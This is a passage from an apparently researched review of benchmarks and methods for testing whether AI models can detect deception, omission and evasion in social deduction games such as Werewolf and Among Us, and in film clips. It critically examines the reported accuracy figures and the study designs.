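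Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Words with higher weights tended to affect the result more, but the weights were an unreliable guide to which words mattered. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), removing the highest weight often left the prediction unchanged, and changing a decision required removing many words.

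Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They trained models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, then gave each set of weights to a simpler model. The original weights helped the simpler model more than the artificial ones did, so they had captured something useful about the words. According to the survey, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as using learned weights on some datasets, so attention could hardly explain much there. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights can offer one plausible explanation without being the only one.

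These studies used much simpler models than Qwen2.5-VL, which has 28 layers with many heads in each. By the middle layers, its tokens have exchanged information many times, so the token for a square showing Beverley may also contain information about Penny. This makes a map from one layer even harder to interpret.

The method adds to the scores used to calculate AttnMean, so AttnMean was almost certain to rise. Its large increase, from 3.26 to 26.20, therefore isn't evidence that the method works. Only the accuracy results can show whether the change was useful, since attention went up but accuracy went down with a fixed bias of 100.

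The accuracy results are also better evidence than an attention map, because Ouyang and colleagues changed the attention and the answers changed too. But the bias gives the model the correct match between lines and people, in a form that is easier to use than a list of coordinates, rather than only strengthening links the model had already made. The gains show that this information is useful, but not necessarily that weak attention caused the original errors.

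A helpful control would be to bias the model's attention towards the wrong player. If the model did just as well when Ben's words directed its attention to Carla, the improvement would not come from finding the right speaker. Researchers could also cover the part of the picture with the highest attention weights and see whether the answer changed. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a similar check on legal texts, removing the sentences that receive the most attention.

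### Finding the speaker from sound

People in a group conversation can tell who is talking without a labelled transcript, because they can hear the speaker's voice and see their lips move. Several studies from 2026 test whether models can do the same.

Jung, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ordinal-Matching Bias in Audio-Visual LLMs*, made artificial videos in which four to six animals each say the name of one country. The models had to identify which animal said a given word, or which word a given animal said. With four animals, three open models were right between 26% and 34% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The models mostly matched words to animals in order, pairing the first word spoken with the first animal from left to right and top to bottom, the second word with the second animal, and so on. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers followed this pattern 70% to 75% of the time.

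To check that position was causing the errors, Jung and colleagues changed the coordinates that the models received for each part of the picture, without changing the picture. The answers followed the altered coordinates. The researchers then trained two of the models on 400 artificial videos in which people spoke in random order. With four animals, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from about 26% to more than 97%. Training on similar videos in which the speaking order matched the seating order didn't help.

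On real videos, the improvement was smaller and less consistent. Qwen2.5-Omni gained 15.9 points on one set of questions about speakers, but only 3.6 on another. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a commercial model from 2026, scored between 95.6% and 98.1% on the animal videos without special training. So not all current models have this problem, although a video in which each animal says one word is much easier to follow than an argument between six Werewolf players.

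*Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) locates the error inside the models. The models represented spoken words by when they occurred and animals by where they were in the picture, so to answer a question, they had to convert a time into a place, or the reverse. The researchers ran the models with some of the correct pairings in the prompt, then copied parts of the resulting internal activity into runs without those hints. Accuracy improved when they copied activity from the conversion stage, but hardly changed when they copied it from the stage before. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it shows that changing one stage of the calculation improves accuracy.

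In another test, a separate program detected who was speaking from the sound and lip movements and drew a red box around that person, so nobody had to supply the boxes. Without further training, the gains were small. On one set of questions about real conversations, Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 44.9% to 45.6%. A box around someone who wasn't speaking gave 44.8%, and a box in a random place gave 44.5%, so the gain seems to depend on marking the right person. After training on 400 artificial videos with boxes, the model reached 48.8%, compared with 46.9% after training without boxes.

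Detecting lip movements takes more frames than most models receive; Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used eight per clip. *HumanOmni-Speaker* (2026) describes a model with an extra component for fast, small movements. Its developers trained this component on large collections of videos of people talking, then trained the whole system on about 1.5 million examples of tasks such as transcribing speech, reading lips and identifying speakers.

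*Omni-MMSI* comes closest to the conditions at the table, giving the model only the raw sound and video of the games, with no transcript, speaker labels or boxes. Without these aids, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the Ego4D games fell from 46.0% to 36.1% for speaking targets and from 44.6% to 39.3% for pronouns. People's scores fell from 80.0% to 60.0% and from 90.0% to 83.3%. The procedure may partly explain the drop for people, since each participant watched the raw clip first and then saw it again with the labels.

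The main difficulty was working out who had said what. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed only 44.8% of the utterances in the Ego4D games to the right player, and 50.6% in the YouTube games. Omni-MMSI describes a system that starts with a photograph and a short voice recording of each player, and uses separate programs to match voices and faces to the players. It attributed 71.1% of the utterances correctly in the Ego4D games and 67.6% in the YouTube games. In identifying whom a speaker was addressing and whom a pronoun referred to, the system was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini received the same photographs and recordings.

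Even with these references, the system attributed about three in ten utterances to the wrong player. For lie detection, this mistake could be worse than missing a facial expression. If the system attributes Ben's claim about the swap to Carla, it will compare the claim with what Carla could have seen during the night, and would reach a correct conclusion about Ben only by luck.

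## Keeping track of what each speaker knows

Many lies in Werewolf sound reasonable on their own, and a listener can detect them only when they conflict with someone else's claim. To notice the conflict, a listener has to remember who said what and work out what each speaker could have known.

Suppose the same four players play a third round with two Werewolves, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker, an Insomniac and a Villager. Ana says, "I'm the Seer. I looked at Ben's card, and he's the Villager." Carla says, "I'm the Troublemaker, and I swapped Ben's card with Dev's." Then Dev says, "No, you didn't. I'm the Insomniac, and I still had my card when I woke up."

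| Speaker | Claim | What someone in that role would know | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Seer; Ben had the Villager card | Ben's card before any swaps | Ben, or the real Seer |
| Carla | Troublemaker; swapped Ben's card with Dev's | That she made the swap, but not which cards she moved | The real Troublemaker, or anyone who saw either card afterwards |
| Dev | Insomniac; kept his card | His own card at the end of the night | The real Insomniac, or a Troublemaker who had moved his card |

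Carla and Dev can't both be telling the truth. The Insomniac looks after the Troublemaker has acted, so if Carla had made the swap, Dev would have found Ben's card in front of him.

Considering what each player believed the other knew helps show which of them is lying. Suppose Carla is a Werewolf. Most players never see their cards again after the deal, so she thinks Dev doesn't know where his card ended up. A belief like this, about what someone else knows, is called a nested belief. Carla's is wrong, which explains why she told a lie that Dev could expose at once.

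If Carla were honest and Dev had started as a Werewolf, her swap would have given his Werewolf card to Ben and put Dev on the village's side, so he would have had good reason to agree with her. Carla is therefore the more likely liar.

Whether a listener can catch a lie also depends on when it is told. When Carla first mentions the swap, nothing in the conversation contradicts her, so no listener could catch the lie from the words alone. If she repeats it after Dev's reply, a careful listener could catch it. MIDA would label both statements FALSE and count them equally.

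### Removing the earlier dialogue

Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by removing it from the prompt. Without it, GPT-4o-mini judged 17 of the 127 novice claims correctly, down from 50. Its binary accuracy therefore fell from 39.4% to 13.4%, but its overall accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.2%.

Both changes probably have the same cause. The model seems to have answered NEUTRAL more often when it had nothing to check a claim against. NEUTRAL is wrong for every factual claim but right for most of the statements.

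Without the conversation, the model became slightly better at recognising persuasion strategies. Its average F1 rose from 53.9 to 56.3, and its score for spotting statements that offer evidence rose from 49.0 to 56.1. A question, for example, is usually recognisable without knowing what came before it. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model can identify a strategy from the statement itself but must reason about the whole conversation to judge deception.

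The second half of that conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Random guessing would get about 42 of the 127 claims right, so adding the conversation only raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from far below chance to roughly chance. The conversation may just have made the model more likely to answer TRUE or FALSE. For instance, after reading several players declare their roles, the model might treat Carla's line as a factual claim without comparing it with Dev's.

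Researchers could check this by giving the model the conversation from a different game. If it still judged about 50 claims correctly, it would be responding to the presence of a conversation rather than to what these players had said.

### A memory board for each player

In a real game, dozens of jokes and questions may separate two conflicting claims. Kang and colleagues designed the Dynamic Social Epistemic Memory (DSEM) to keep the relevant information together. It stores a file called a Memory Board for each player. After Dev's reply, Carla's might look like this:

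| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Initial role, and the basis for it | Troublemaker, because she said so |
| Night actions | Swapped Ben's card with Dev's |
| Information observed at night | None |
| Heard during the day | Ana says Ben is the Villager; Dev says he kept his card |
| Known facts | Her account conflicts with Dev's |
| Connections | Dev accuses her of lying |
| Reactions | Went quiet after Dev spoke |
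| Patterns over time | None yet |
| History | Claimed to be the Troublemaker; Dev contradicted her |

Kang and colleagues write the update rule as:

M_p(t+1) = f(M_p(t), E(t+1), O(t+1))

M_p(t) is player p's board at step t, E(t+1) is the next event, such as a statement, and O(t+1) is any observation that goes with it. The function f is a language model following a prompt, rather than a fixed formula. The process has four steps:

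1. After each statement, the model receives the statement, its time and speaker, the earlier conversation and part of the current board.
2. It returns a list of changes, such as facts to add or remove. The prompt tells it to leave a field unknown if the evidence is too weak.
3. A program merges the changes into the players' files.
4. When the model has to judge a statement, the program adds a shortened version of the latest board to the prompt, alongside the conversation.

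The boards come from the conversation the model already has, so they can help only by organising it. They could also make a lie look more credible, because the role field doesn't separate roles that players claimed from roles that the model inferred. If the model writes "Troublemaker" on Carla's board, later prompts may present her lie as fact.

There is also no field for nested beliefs. The model could write "Carla thinks Dev can't check" as free text, but it isn't prompted to. By contrast, *AVCORP* (2026), a collection of examples for training lie detectors, pairs labels for deceptive tactics with written chains of nested beliefs.

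#### Three more correct claims

The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results on the novice recordings using the memory boards, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, retrieval, and theory-of-mind prompting. Retrieval searches stored text for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Theory-of-mind prompting breaks the problem into questions about what people believe and want.

| Method | Claims right, out of 127 | Binary accuracy | Macro-F1 |
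|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 50 | 39.4% | 44.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 52 | 40.9% | 45.9 |
| Retrieval | 38 | 29.9% | 44.3 |
| Theory-of-mind prompting | 16 | 12.6% | 28.5 |
| Memory boards | 53 | 41.7% | 47.8 |
| Random guessing | 42 | 33.1% | 23.7 |

The memory boards raised binary accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, or three more correct claims. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only other model tested with them, also gained three, from 43 to 46. Players repeat themselves, so one lie told three times could account for a gain of this size. The boards improved every score that Kang and colleagues reported for both models, which is mildly encouraging. But they beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by one correct claim and require an extra call to the model after every statement.

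The gain also disappeared when Kang and colleagues combined the boards with information about the speaker's face or voice, or with video frames. GPT-4o-mini then judged 32 to 38 claims correctly, fewer than it did with the transcript alone.

With theory-of-mind prompting, the model got by far the fewest claims right, and its macro-F1 was below the 30.5 it would get by always answering NEUTRAL. Overall accuracy fell to 44.2%, so the model must also have misjudged many jokes and questions. This suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer format, so the result does not show that thinking about beliefs is harmful. Kang and colleagues give few details of how they set up this comparison.

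A better test of the memory would be to have a person fill in the boards correctly from the transcript. If correct boards didn't help either, poor record-keeping would not be what limits the models' performance.

### Working backwards from actions to beliefs

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is a similar test in a simpler setting. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions between two simulated people in a household. Each question combines a video with text, which may be a conversation or a description of events not shown in the video.

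In one example, John asks Mary where the beer is. She sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. If Mary was trying to hinder John, where did she least expect the beer to be? The answer is the coffee table, because she would have been trying to mislead him and told the truth by accident.

Shi and colleagues approach such questions through inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts with a person's beliefs and goals and works out what they should do. Inverse planning starts with what the person did and looks for the beliefs and goals that would best explain it. Their system, LIMP, works as follows:

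1. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video. GPT-4o combines this list with the text and fills in gaps, such as an object that someone's hand was covering.
2. GPT-4o turns each possible answer into a hypothesis, H. This includes what the person believes about the world, whether they want to help, hinder or act independently, and what they think the other person wants.
3. For each step, GPT-4o estimates how likely the person's actions and words would be if H were true.
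4. The system multiplies these estimates together and chooses the answer with the highest result.

In symbols, where a_t is the person's action at step t and u_t is what they say:

P(H | everything observed) ∝ P(H) × Π_t P(a_t | earlier events, H) × Π_t P(u_t | earlier events, H)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and Π_t means multiplying over all the steps. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

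The same reasoning works for Carla and Dev. The table uses invented probabilities and considers only two explanations.

| | Carla is lying | Dev is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Carla would claim the swap | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that Dev would then deny it | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Final probability | 82% | 18% |

After Carla's claim alone, the probability that she is lying would be only 20%, because real Troublemakers usually report their swaps. After Dev's reply, she is more likely to be lying than telling the truth. The 0.05 figure is low because a Werewolf would gain little by denying a swap that had just got rid of his card.

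#### From 51% to 95%

Eighteen people averaged 93.5% on a sample of 90 MuMA-ToM questions. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%. On the full set, LIMP scored 76.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.4%, and GPT-4o 50.6%.

Better information about what happened made little difference without inverse planning. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the correct list of actions, and LIMP scored 55.3% without its inverse-planning step.

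The models had particular trouble with people who wanted to hinder someone, and often couldn't distinguish deliberate obstruction from a failed attempt to help. Shi and colleagues suggest that writing a lie for a character with a given goal is much easier for language models than recognising that a character is lying. Inverse planning takes advantage of this, since the model only has to estimate how likely someone with a given goal is to make a particular statement.

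These scores are now largely out of date. *AutoToM* (2025), which constructs the hypotheses and their variables automatically, reached 81.4%. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a method that tracks which evidence each person had access to. The method scored 92.6% with GPT-4o and 94.6% with GPT-5.4, about the same as people. GPT-4o had scored 50.6% without such help, so most of the improvement seems to come from organising the problem better rather than from a newer model. But this method works from a list of events already combined from the video and text, so its scores are weaker evidence of whether the model can follow the video itself.

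Werewolf is harder in several ways. MuMA-ToM involves only two people, and its questions supply conditions that a Werewolf player would have to work out, such as "if Jessica knows what is inside the cabinet". The seven cards in Carla's round could be dealt to the four players in 480 ways, even before anyone moved a card. A program can easily list them all, but it is much harder to estimate how likely a nervous novice or a practised liar is to say a particular thing in each case.

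There is some evidence that the approach can work in a group game. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues used a separate probabilistic model to track players' likely roles in Avalon, while a language model handled the conversation. Their system was the first language-model player to beat people at the game. Testing the same division of labour on MIDA would be more promising than adding fields to the memory boards.

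### When models play the game themselves

Researchers have few recordings of people playing, but models can play thousands of games against one another while a computer logs every move. These games show whether a model can identify a liar through conversation, though the liar is also a model.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 text-only games with eight players: four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor, who can protect one player each night. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker had also labeled it deceptive 71% to 73% of the time. Overall, the players' judgments were 52% accurate.

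The precision is less impressive given that the speakers marked 69.4% of all their own statements as deceptive. A player who distrusted every statement would have had a precision and an accuracy of 69.4%. Even the Villagers marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive. The label covers leaving something out and redirecting attention as well as lying, and it depends entirely on how the model interprets its own words.

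The published figures also conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of the Werewolves' turns, but the results cover 324 statements and classify 56 of the Werewolves' 74 as deceptive. The counts of right and wrong judgments give an accuracy of about 57%, not the reported 52%. Both are lower than the accuracy from judging every statement deceptive, so the study offers little evidence that the players could detect deception.

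*Who's the Impostor?* (Fu, 2025) used a simpler text game. Three of the four players receive the same word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words, then vote on who has the different word. In 90,720 games between nine models, the impostor's win rate ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%. Models that were better at identifying the impostor tended to have better results (r = 0.61, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). A model's influence on the outcome was more closely correlated with how central it was in the network of votes (r = 0.87). A player can therefore be influential without being especially good at spotting the impostor.

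#### Checking what players say against what they saw

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game of the same name that adds pictures. Six players move around a map of ten rooms. Five are crew members with tasks to complete, and the sixth is an impostor who tries to kill them. Each player receives pictures of the map and the current room, along with a written summary of what is visible. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

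To produce QUACK's labels, GPT-5.5 extracted the claims from each statement, and a program compared them with the game's log. A human check of 200 claims found both the extraction and the verdict correct in 199 cases. This makes the labels much more reliable than a model's report of its own honesty.

Yuan and colleagues ran 270 games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, leading models from the first half of 2026. The crew voted out the impostor after 75.2% of meetings where the impostor told a checkable lie. The figure was 58.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the crew and 86.8% with GPT-5.5. These numbers don't show that the crew noticed the lie, because 69.1% of all ejections removed the impostor and Yuan and colleagues don't report a separate figure for meetings without a checkable lie.

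Honest players often made false claims too. Of the crew's checkable claims about where people had been, 15.1% contradicted the speaker's own record, while 22.1% of the impostor's checkable claims were false. The two measures cover slightly different kinds of claims, but if all six players made the same number of claims, most of the false ones would come from the crew. A false claim is therefore only weak evidence that the speaker is the impostor.

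In 45.0% of the players' accusations, the accuser had seen something relevant. In another 43.4%, someone else had already named the suspect in that meeting, and in 11.5% neither was true. An accuser who repeats someone else's suspicion may be reasoning sensibly or just following the group.

#### What a win can hide

Yuan and colleagues also tested the game without pictures. In 30 games with GPT-5.5 in every role, the crew won 76.7% with pictures and 80.0% without them, a difference of one game. But without pictures, the share of false claims about people's locations rose from 12.4% to 17.4%, and the crew worked less efficiently.

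This test shows that a crew can win just as often without seeing any pictures. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 can't use them, because the written summary already described the people and movements in the room. Crews can also win by finishing their tasks, surviving until time runs out, or because the impostor makes an obvious mistake. When Claude Opus 4.7 played every role, the crew won 90.0% of games, even though it voted out the impostor after only 46.7% of meetings with a checkable lie.

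Win rates still partly reflect how well models detect deception. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games modelled on Among Us, the video game that also inspired QUACK. Mirakhor asked players at set points in each meeting whom they suspected. Ratings calculated from wins correlated strongly with crew members' ability to identify the impostor (r = 0.81), but only weakly with impostors' ability to deceive (r = 0.22). A crew that wins often is probably good at finding impostors, but the rating doesn't show whether the crew relies on its own observations, other players' claims or a habit of voting with the majority.

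Changing the roles can also separate skills that ordinary games combine. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, who wins by being voted out, like the Tanner in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Players then have to decide whose deception to act on, because the most suspicious player may want to be voted out.

A model that detects other models' lies well might do better or worse with people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, GPT-4-Turbo tried to identify the mafia from transcripts of Mafia games. It was less accurate on 35 games between GPT-4o players than on games between people. Yuan and colleagues say that a person could take any seat in QUACK, so researchers could compare how well the same crew detects human and model impostors. The players would still communicate through text, which leaves out the hesitation or glance that might give Carla away.

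## Recognising omission, evasion and accidental leaks

A player can mislead the others without saying anything false. Suppose Carla is the Robber in a fourth round. During the night she takes Ben's card and sees it is a Werewolf, which puts her on the Werewolves' side. When Dev asks what she did, she says, "I was the Robber, and I took Ben's card." This is true, and MIDA's rules would label it TRUE. But Dev will probably assume that she would have mentioned a Werewolf if she had seen one.

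Information manipulation theory explains why such answers work. In the late 1980s, the communication researcher Steven McCornack asked people what they would say in situations that had led others to lie, without telling them to lie or to be honest. Their answers typically mixed true and false elements, so he couldn't sort them into truths and lies. He later analysed them using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners expect four things of a speaker:

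- Quantity: the speaker gives all the relevant information.
- Quality: the speaker says nothing false.
- Relation: the speaker keeps to the point.
- Manner: the speaker is clear.

According to the theory, people deceive by breaking one of these expectations without the listener noticing. Carla broke the first, and Dev filled the gap himself because he assumed she had told him everything that mattered. If she had said "I won't tell you what the card was", he would have known just as little, but she wouldn't have misled him.

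People can also deceive without leaving anything out, by actively offering true statements that create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this "paltering". Mary paltered when she told her boyfriend about Valentino's illness instead of her date with Valentino.

*Information Manipulation Theory 2* (McCornack, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) describes deception as a kind of problem-solving, in which a speaker with something awkward to hide looks for a quick answer that will do. Omission often suits this purpose because it takes less effort than some other forms of deceit, as *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* (Burgoon, 2015) notes. Yet most research on verbal signs of lying uses completely invented stories, according to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* (Vrij,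 Fisher and Leal, 2022). The signs found in those stories may not appear when someone leaves out a fact.

### Six answers to one question

Bian and colleagues' InfoCon benchmark has six categories. The table shows how Carla might produce each one and the label MIDA's rules would probably give it.

| InfoCon category | What Carla says | InfoCon's two-way group | MIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | "I was the Robber. I took Ben's card, and it was a Werewolf." | Consistent | TRUE |
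| Selective withholding | "I was the Robber, and I took Ben's card." | Consistent | TRUE |
| Inadvertent leakage | "Don't vote for Ben, he isn't a Werewolf any more." (She meant to hide that she had seen his card.) | Consistent | TRUE |
| Fabrication | "I was the Seer, and I looked at two centre cards." | Inconsistent | FALSE |
| Evasion | "Why does everyone keep asking me? Ben's hardly said a word." | Inconsistent | NEUTRAL |
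| Defensive counterclaim | "No, I don't! You're just trying to save yourself." (Dev has accused her of having a Werewolf card.) | Inconsistent | FALSE |

Some of these categories differ only slightly. Someone who withholds gives part of the requested information, while someone who evades gives none. Unlike a fabrication, a counterclaim answers a challenge. Disclosure and leakage can use the same words and differ in whether the speaker meant to reveal the information.

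An answer labelled "consistent" is consistent with truthful communication but may not be honest. Carla's half-answer gets the same label as her full confession, even though she gave it to mislead Dev. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that withholding information can mislead, and that evasion need not involve a falsehood. The two-way score therefore doesn't measure how well a model detects deception, because a model could sort every clip correctly without separating Carla's omission from an honest answer.

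The rates of these categories also vary widely between settings. *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), the first formal test of the revised theory, found that falsehoods were more common than vagueness within deceptive messages, and vagueness was more common than irrelevance. This ranking did not include omission. In InfoCon's films, fabrications and counterclaims together outnumber evasions by about five to one, which roughly fits the ranking. In the Werewolf games, evasions outnumber fabrications and counterclaims combined. Players in these games have good reason to change the subject, since they face repeated questions about a card they must hide.

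### Labels from the whole story

To label InfoCon's 29,480 clips, Bian and colleagues started from the full sources. For each film, they used the complete video and an independent text, such as the screenplay or the book behind it. For the games, they used the players' roles. Several copies of a GPT model then divided up the work:

1. One established the facts.
2. One worked out what the speaker knew at that moment.
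3. One decided what an honest speaker would have been expected to say.
4. One compared the reply with those facts and expectations.
5. One used the results to choose a category.

A separate check covered the timing, evidence, label and clip quality, and clips that failed were revised or dropped. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Claude, its labels matched GPT's in 89.4% of cases. The two students who checked the labels agreed less often, in 83.0% of cases, but both models followed the same instructions, so they may have made the same mistakes.

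The tested models receive none of this evidence, only the picture and sound of a clip that lasts at most 12 seconds. In a clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that he will want to buy. The label is selective withholding, because the source shows that she is deliberately not mentioning what the thing is or why it matters. Someone who saw only the clip would know she was proposing a sale, but not whether she was hiding anything.

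### What the models recognised

Bian and colleagues tested eleven multimodal models zero-shot on 4,022 clips. AffectGPT, a model built to recognise emotions, had the best macro-F1 for the six categories, at 23.9 out of 100, followed by Qwen3-Omni at 23.6. Guessing all six categories equally often would score about 15, and only three models beat that.

The accuracy results are similar. Answering "full disclosure" for every clip would give 30.4% accuracy, while AffectGPT reached 31.4% and Qwen3-Omni 25.8%. InternVL3.5, given only the video, and Qwen2-Audio, given only the sound, scored almost exactly what they would have by answering "selective withholding" every time.

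On the two-way grouping, Qwen3-Omni's zero-shot accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 56.1% for always answering "consistent", a difference of only about 130 correct answers. The published accuracy of 68.1% for Emotion-LLaMA-v2 can't be right for these clips, because the model's average recall for the two groups was 50.1%, which would limit its accuracy to about 56%.

Training on 25,458 other clips raised Qwen3-Omni's macro-F1 from 23.6 to 39.3. The improvement was uneven.

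| Category | Test clips | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1,224 | 13.0% | 90.6% | 19.1 | 63.1 |
| Selective withholding | 846 | 46.9% | 16.3% | 32.0 | 25.7 |
| Inadvertent leakage | 187 | 21.9% | 0% | 9.2 | 0 |
| Fabrication | 388 | 12.9% | 28.6% | 15.7 | 29.1 |
| Evasion | 972 | 30.0% | 52.9% | 33.4 | 65.7 |
| Defensive counterclaim | 405 | 24.2% | 60.7% | 32.0 | 52.3 |

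The model's score on leakage fell to zero after training, but it had shown almost no ability to detect leaks before. It had labelled about 700 clips as leaks and was right about 41 of them, while picking 700 clips at random would have found about 33. Leaks made up only 0.8% of the training clips, compared with 4.6% of the test, so training did little to encourage the model to predict them. Bian and colleagues argue that the earlier score of 9.2 shows that leakage isn't impossible to learn. Leakage may be learnable, but a score this close to guessing is poor evidence either way.

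The result for withholding is also better than its F1 suggests. Before training, the model applied this label to about 1,640 clips and was right 24.2% of the time, barely more often than if it had picked clips at random. After training, it applied the label to only about 230 clips and missed most of the withheld answers, but it was right 60.5% of the time when it used the label.

### Telling films from games

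Some of the gain from training may come from learning to tell film clips from game clips. In the whole collection, 77.4% of the film clips are consistent with truthful communication and 69.1% of the Werewolf clips are not. Labelling every film clip "consistent" and every game clip "inconsistent" would be right 74.3% of the time, without considering what anyone said. Qwen3-Omni's two-way accuracy after training was 73.0%.

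The rule's score on the test clips could be a few points higher or lower, because the published figures don't separate the test labels for films from those for games. Still, an actor in costume looks very different from friends around a table, and a model could easily learn the difference. Results from older video models trained on InfoCon fit this explanation. CA2ST, for example, reached 70.4% on the two-way grouping but had a macro-F1 of only 18.0 on the six categories. Bian and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise broadly consistent behaviour but not the specific strategy, though CA2ST might instead have recognised the setting.

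Qwen3-Omni must have learned more than how to tell films from games. Answering "full disclosure" for every film and "evasion" for every game would match its accuracy of about 52% on the six categories, but the macro-F1 would be only about 21. When the trained model answered "evasion", it was right 86.7% of the time. Recognising a game wouldn't be enough to achieve this, because at most 65% of the game clips in the test are evasions. Separate scores for films and games would show how much the model had learned about each. Bian and colleagues recommend taking the source into account when interpreting the overall scores, but they don't report separate ones.

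### When the clip can't settle the label

If Dev had only a 12-second recording of Carla saying "I was the Robber, and I took Ben's card", he couldn't know whether she had left anything out. He might have asked only whose card she took, in which case her answer was complete. Or she might have told everyone about the Werewolf a minute before. Labelling her statement an omission requires context that the clip may not contain.

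In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) argues that listeners should judge the content of a statement in context, including what people said before and after it. He also treats judging honesty as a continuing process, because new information can make an account more or less plausible. InfoCon's test allows neither, because the model has no access to earlier answers or to later statements that might contradict the one it is judging.

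The imbalance in the training clips, which contain 10,619 disclosures and 4,516 withheld answers, could explain why training made Qwen3-Omni miss more withheld answers. If nothing in the clips distinguished withholding from full disclosure, a model would be right most often by labelling all of them as disclosures. The trained model came fairly close to doing this. It labelled about 2,290 test clips as disclosures, although only 1,224 were disclosures.

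Bian and colleagues suggest that withholding and leakage require finer reasoning about what speakers know and intend. They note that withholding has more examples than some categories that improved a lot, so rarity can't fully explain the difference. But missing evidence would have the same effect on the scores as poor reasoning. They propose training on equal numbers of each category, which would make the model predict leaks more often but wouldn't show it what Carla had meant to hide.

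They defend the short clips on the grounds that annotators need the full story to label a clip reliably, whereas a test of perception should include only what an observer could see and hear, and every model faces the same restriction. They acknowledge that some clips may not contain enough evidence to identify the category, and say the benchmark measures how much of the strategy a model can recover from a brief view of the exchange.

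This is a good reason to hide the screenplay and the cards, which a real listener wouldn't have, but a weaker reason to hide the earlier conversation. Dev heard the question Carla was answering, and MIDA gives its models that kind of information without revealing anyone's role. Bian and colleagues suggest adding the conversation history in future work.

The benchmark also lacks a human score for the same task, because the students who checked the labels had all the evidence. A model's macro-F1 of 24 would be respectable if people scored 30, but a serious failure if they scored 80. Researchers could ask one group to judge the clips alone and another to judge them with the previous minute of conversation, then give models the same two versions.

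#### With the question included

Tests on political interviews suggest that evasion, at least, is easier to recognise when the question is available. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (*SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026) ran a competition called CLARITY in which systems read a question and a politician's answer. The data consist of 3,756 such pairs from 287 White House transcripts (*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026). One task was to classify each reply as clear, ambivalent or an open refusal. The other was to choose among nine more specific types, such as dodging the question or giving half an answer.

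The best systems had a macro-F1 of 89 on the first task and 68 on the second. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 zero-shot and reported 74 and 50. The 50 is about twice the best zero-shot result on InfoCon, although CLARITY has nine categories and InfoCon has six. The results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 was given transcripts rather than video, and CLARITY accepted any label that at least one annotator had chosen. The annotators often disagreed about the nine types, with a kappa of 0.48.

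CLARITY is also easier because it tests for dodged questions, which a system can recognise from the question and answer alone. Recognising that a clear, direct answer has left out something important also requires knowing what the politician knew. A system with a perfect CLARITY score could therefore label Carla's half-answer a clear reply.

### What actors and players can teach

Film scripts are useful for research because the writer decides what each character knows and wants, so labels are easier to justify than guesses about a stranger's motives. But an actor isn't hiding anything from the audience in the way a card player hides a card from another player. The director may use a close-up or a pause to make sure viewers notice a secret, or remove every sign of it to preserve a surprise. A model trained on such scenes may learn how films show concealment rather than how people conceal things.

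The problem is greatest for accidental leaks. Of InfoCon's 386 examples, 254 come from films, where the slip is scripted and the actor has probably rehearsed it. The other 132, from Werewolf, are real slips, but that is a small number to learn from when leaks can take so many forms.

Werewolf players really do know things that the others don't, and they have to answer without a script. But they face constant questions, whereas people in everyday life often conceal things from someone who never asks. Participants in Turner, Edgley and Olmstead's *Information control in conversations* (1975) recorded an important conversation and then judged 61.5% of their own utterances to be less than completely honest. Films and party games contain few examples of ordinary conversations in which someone quietly avoids a subject to spare a friend's feelings.

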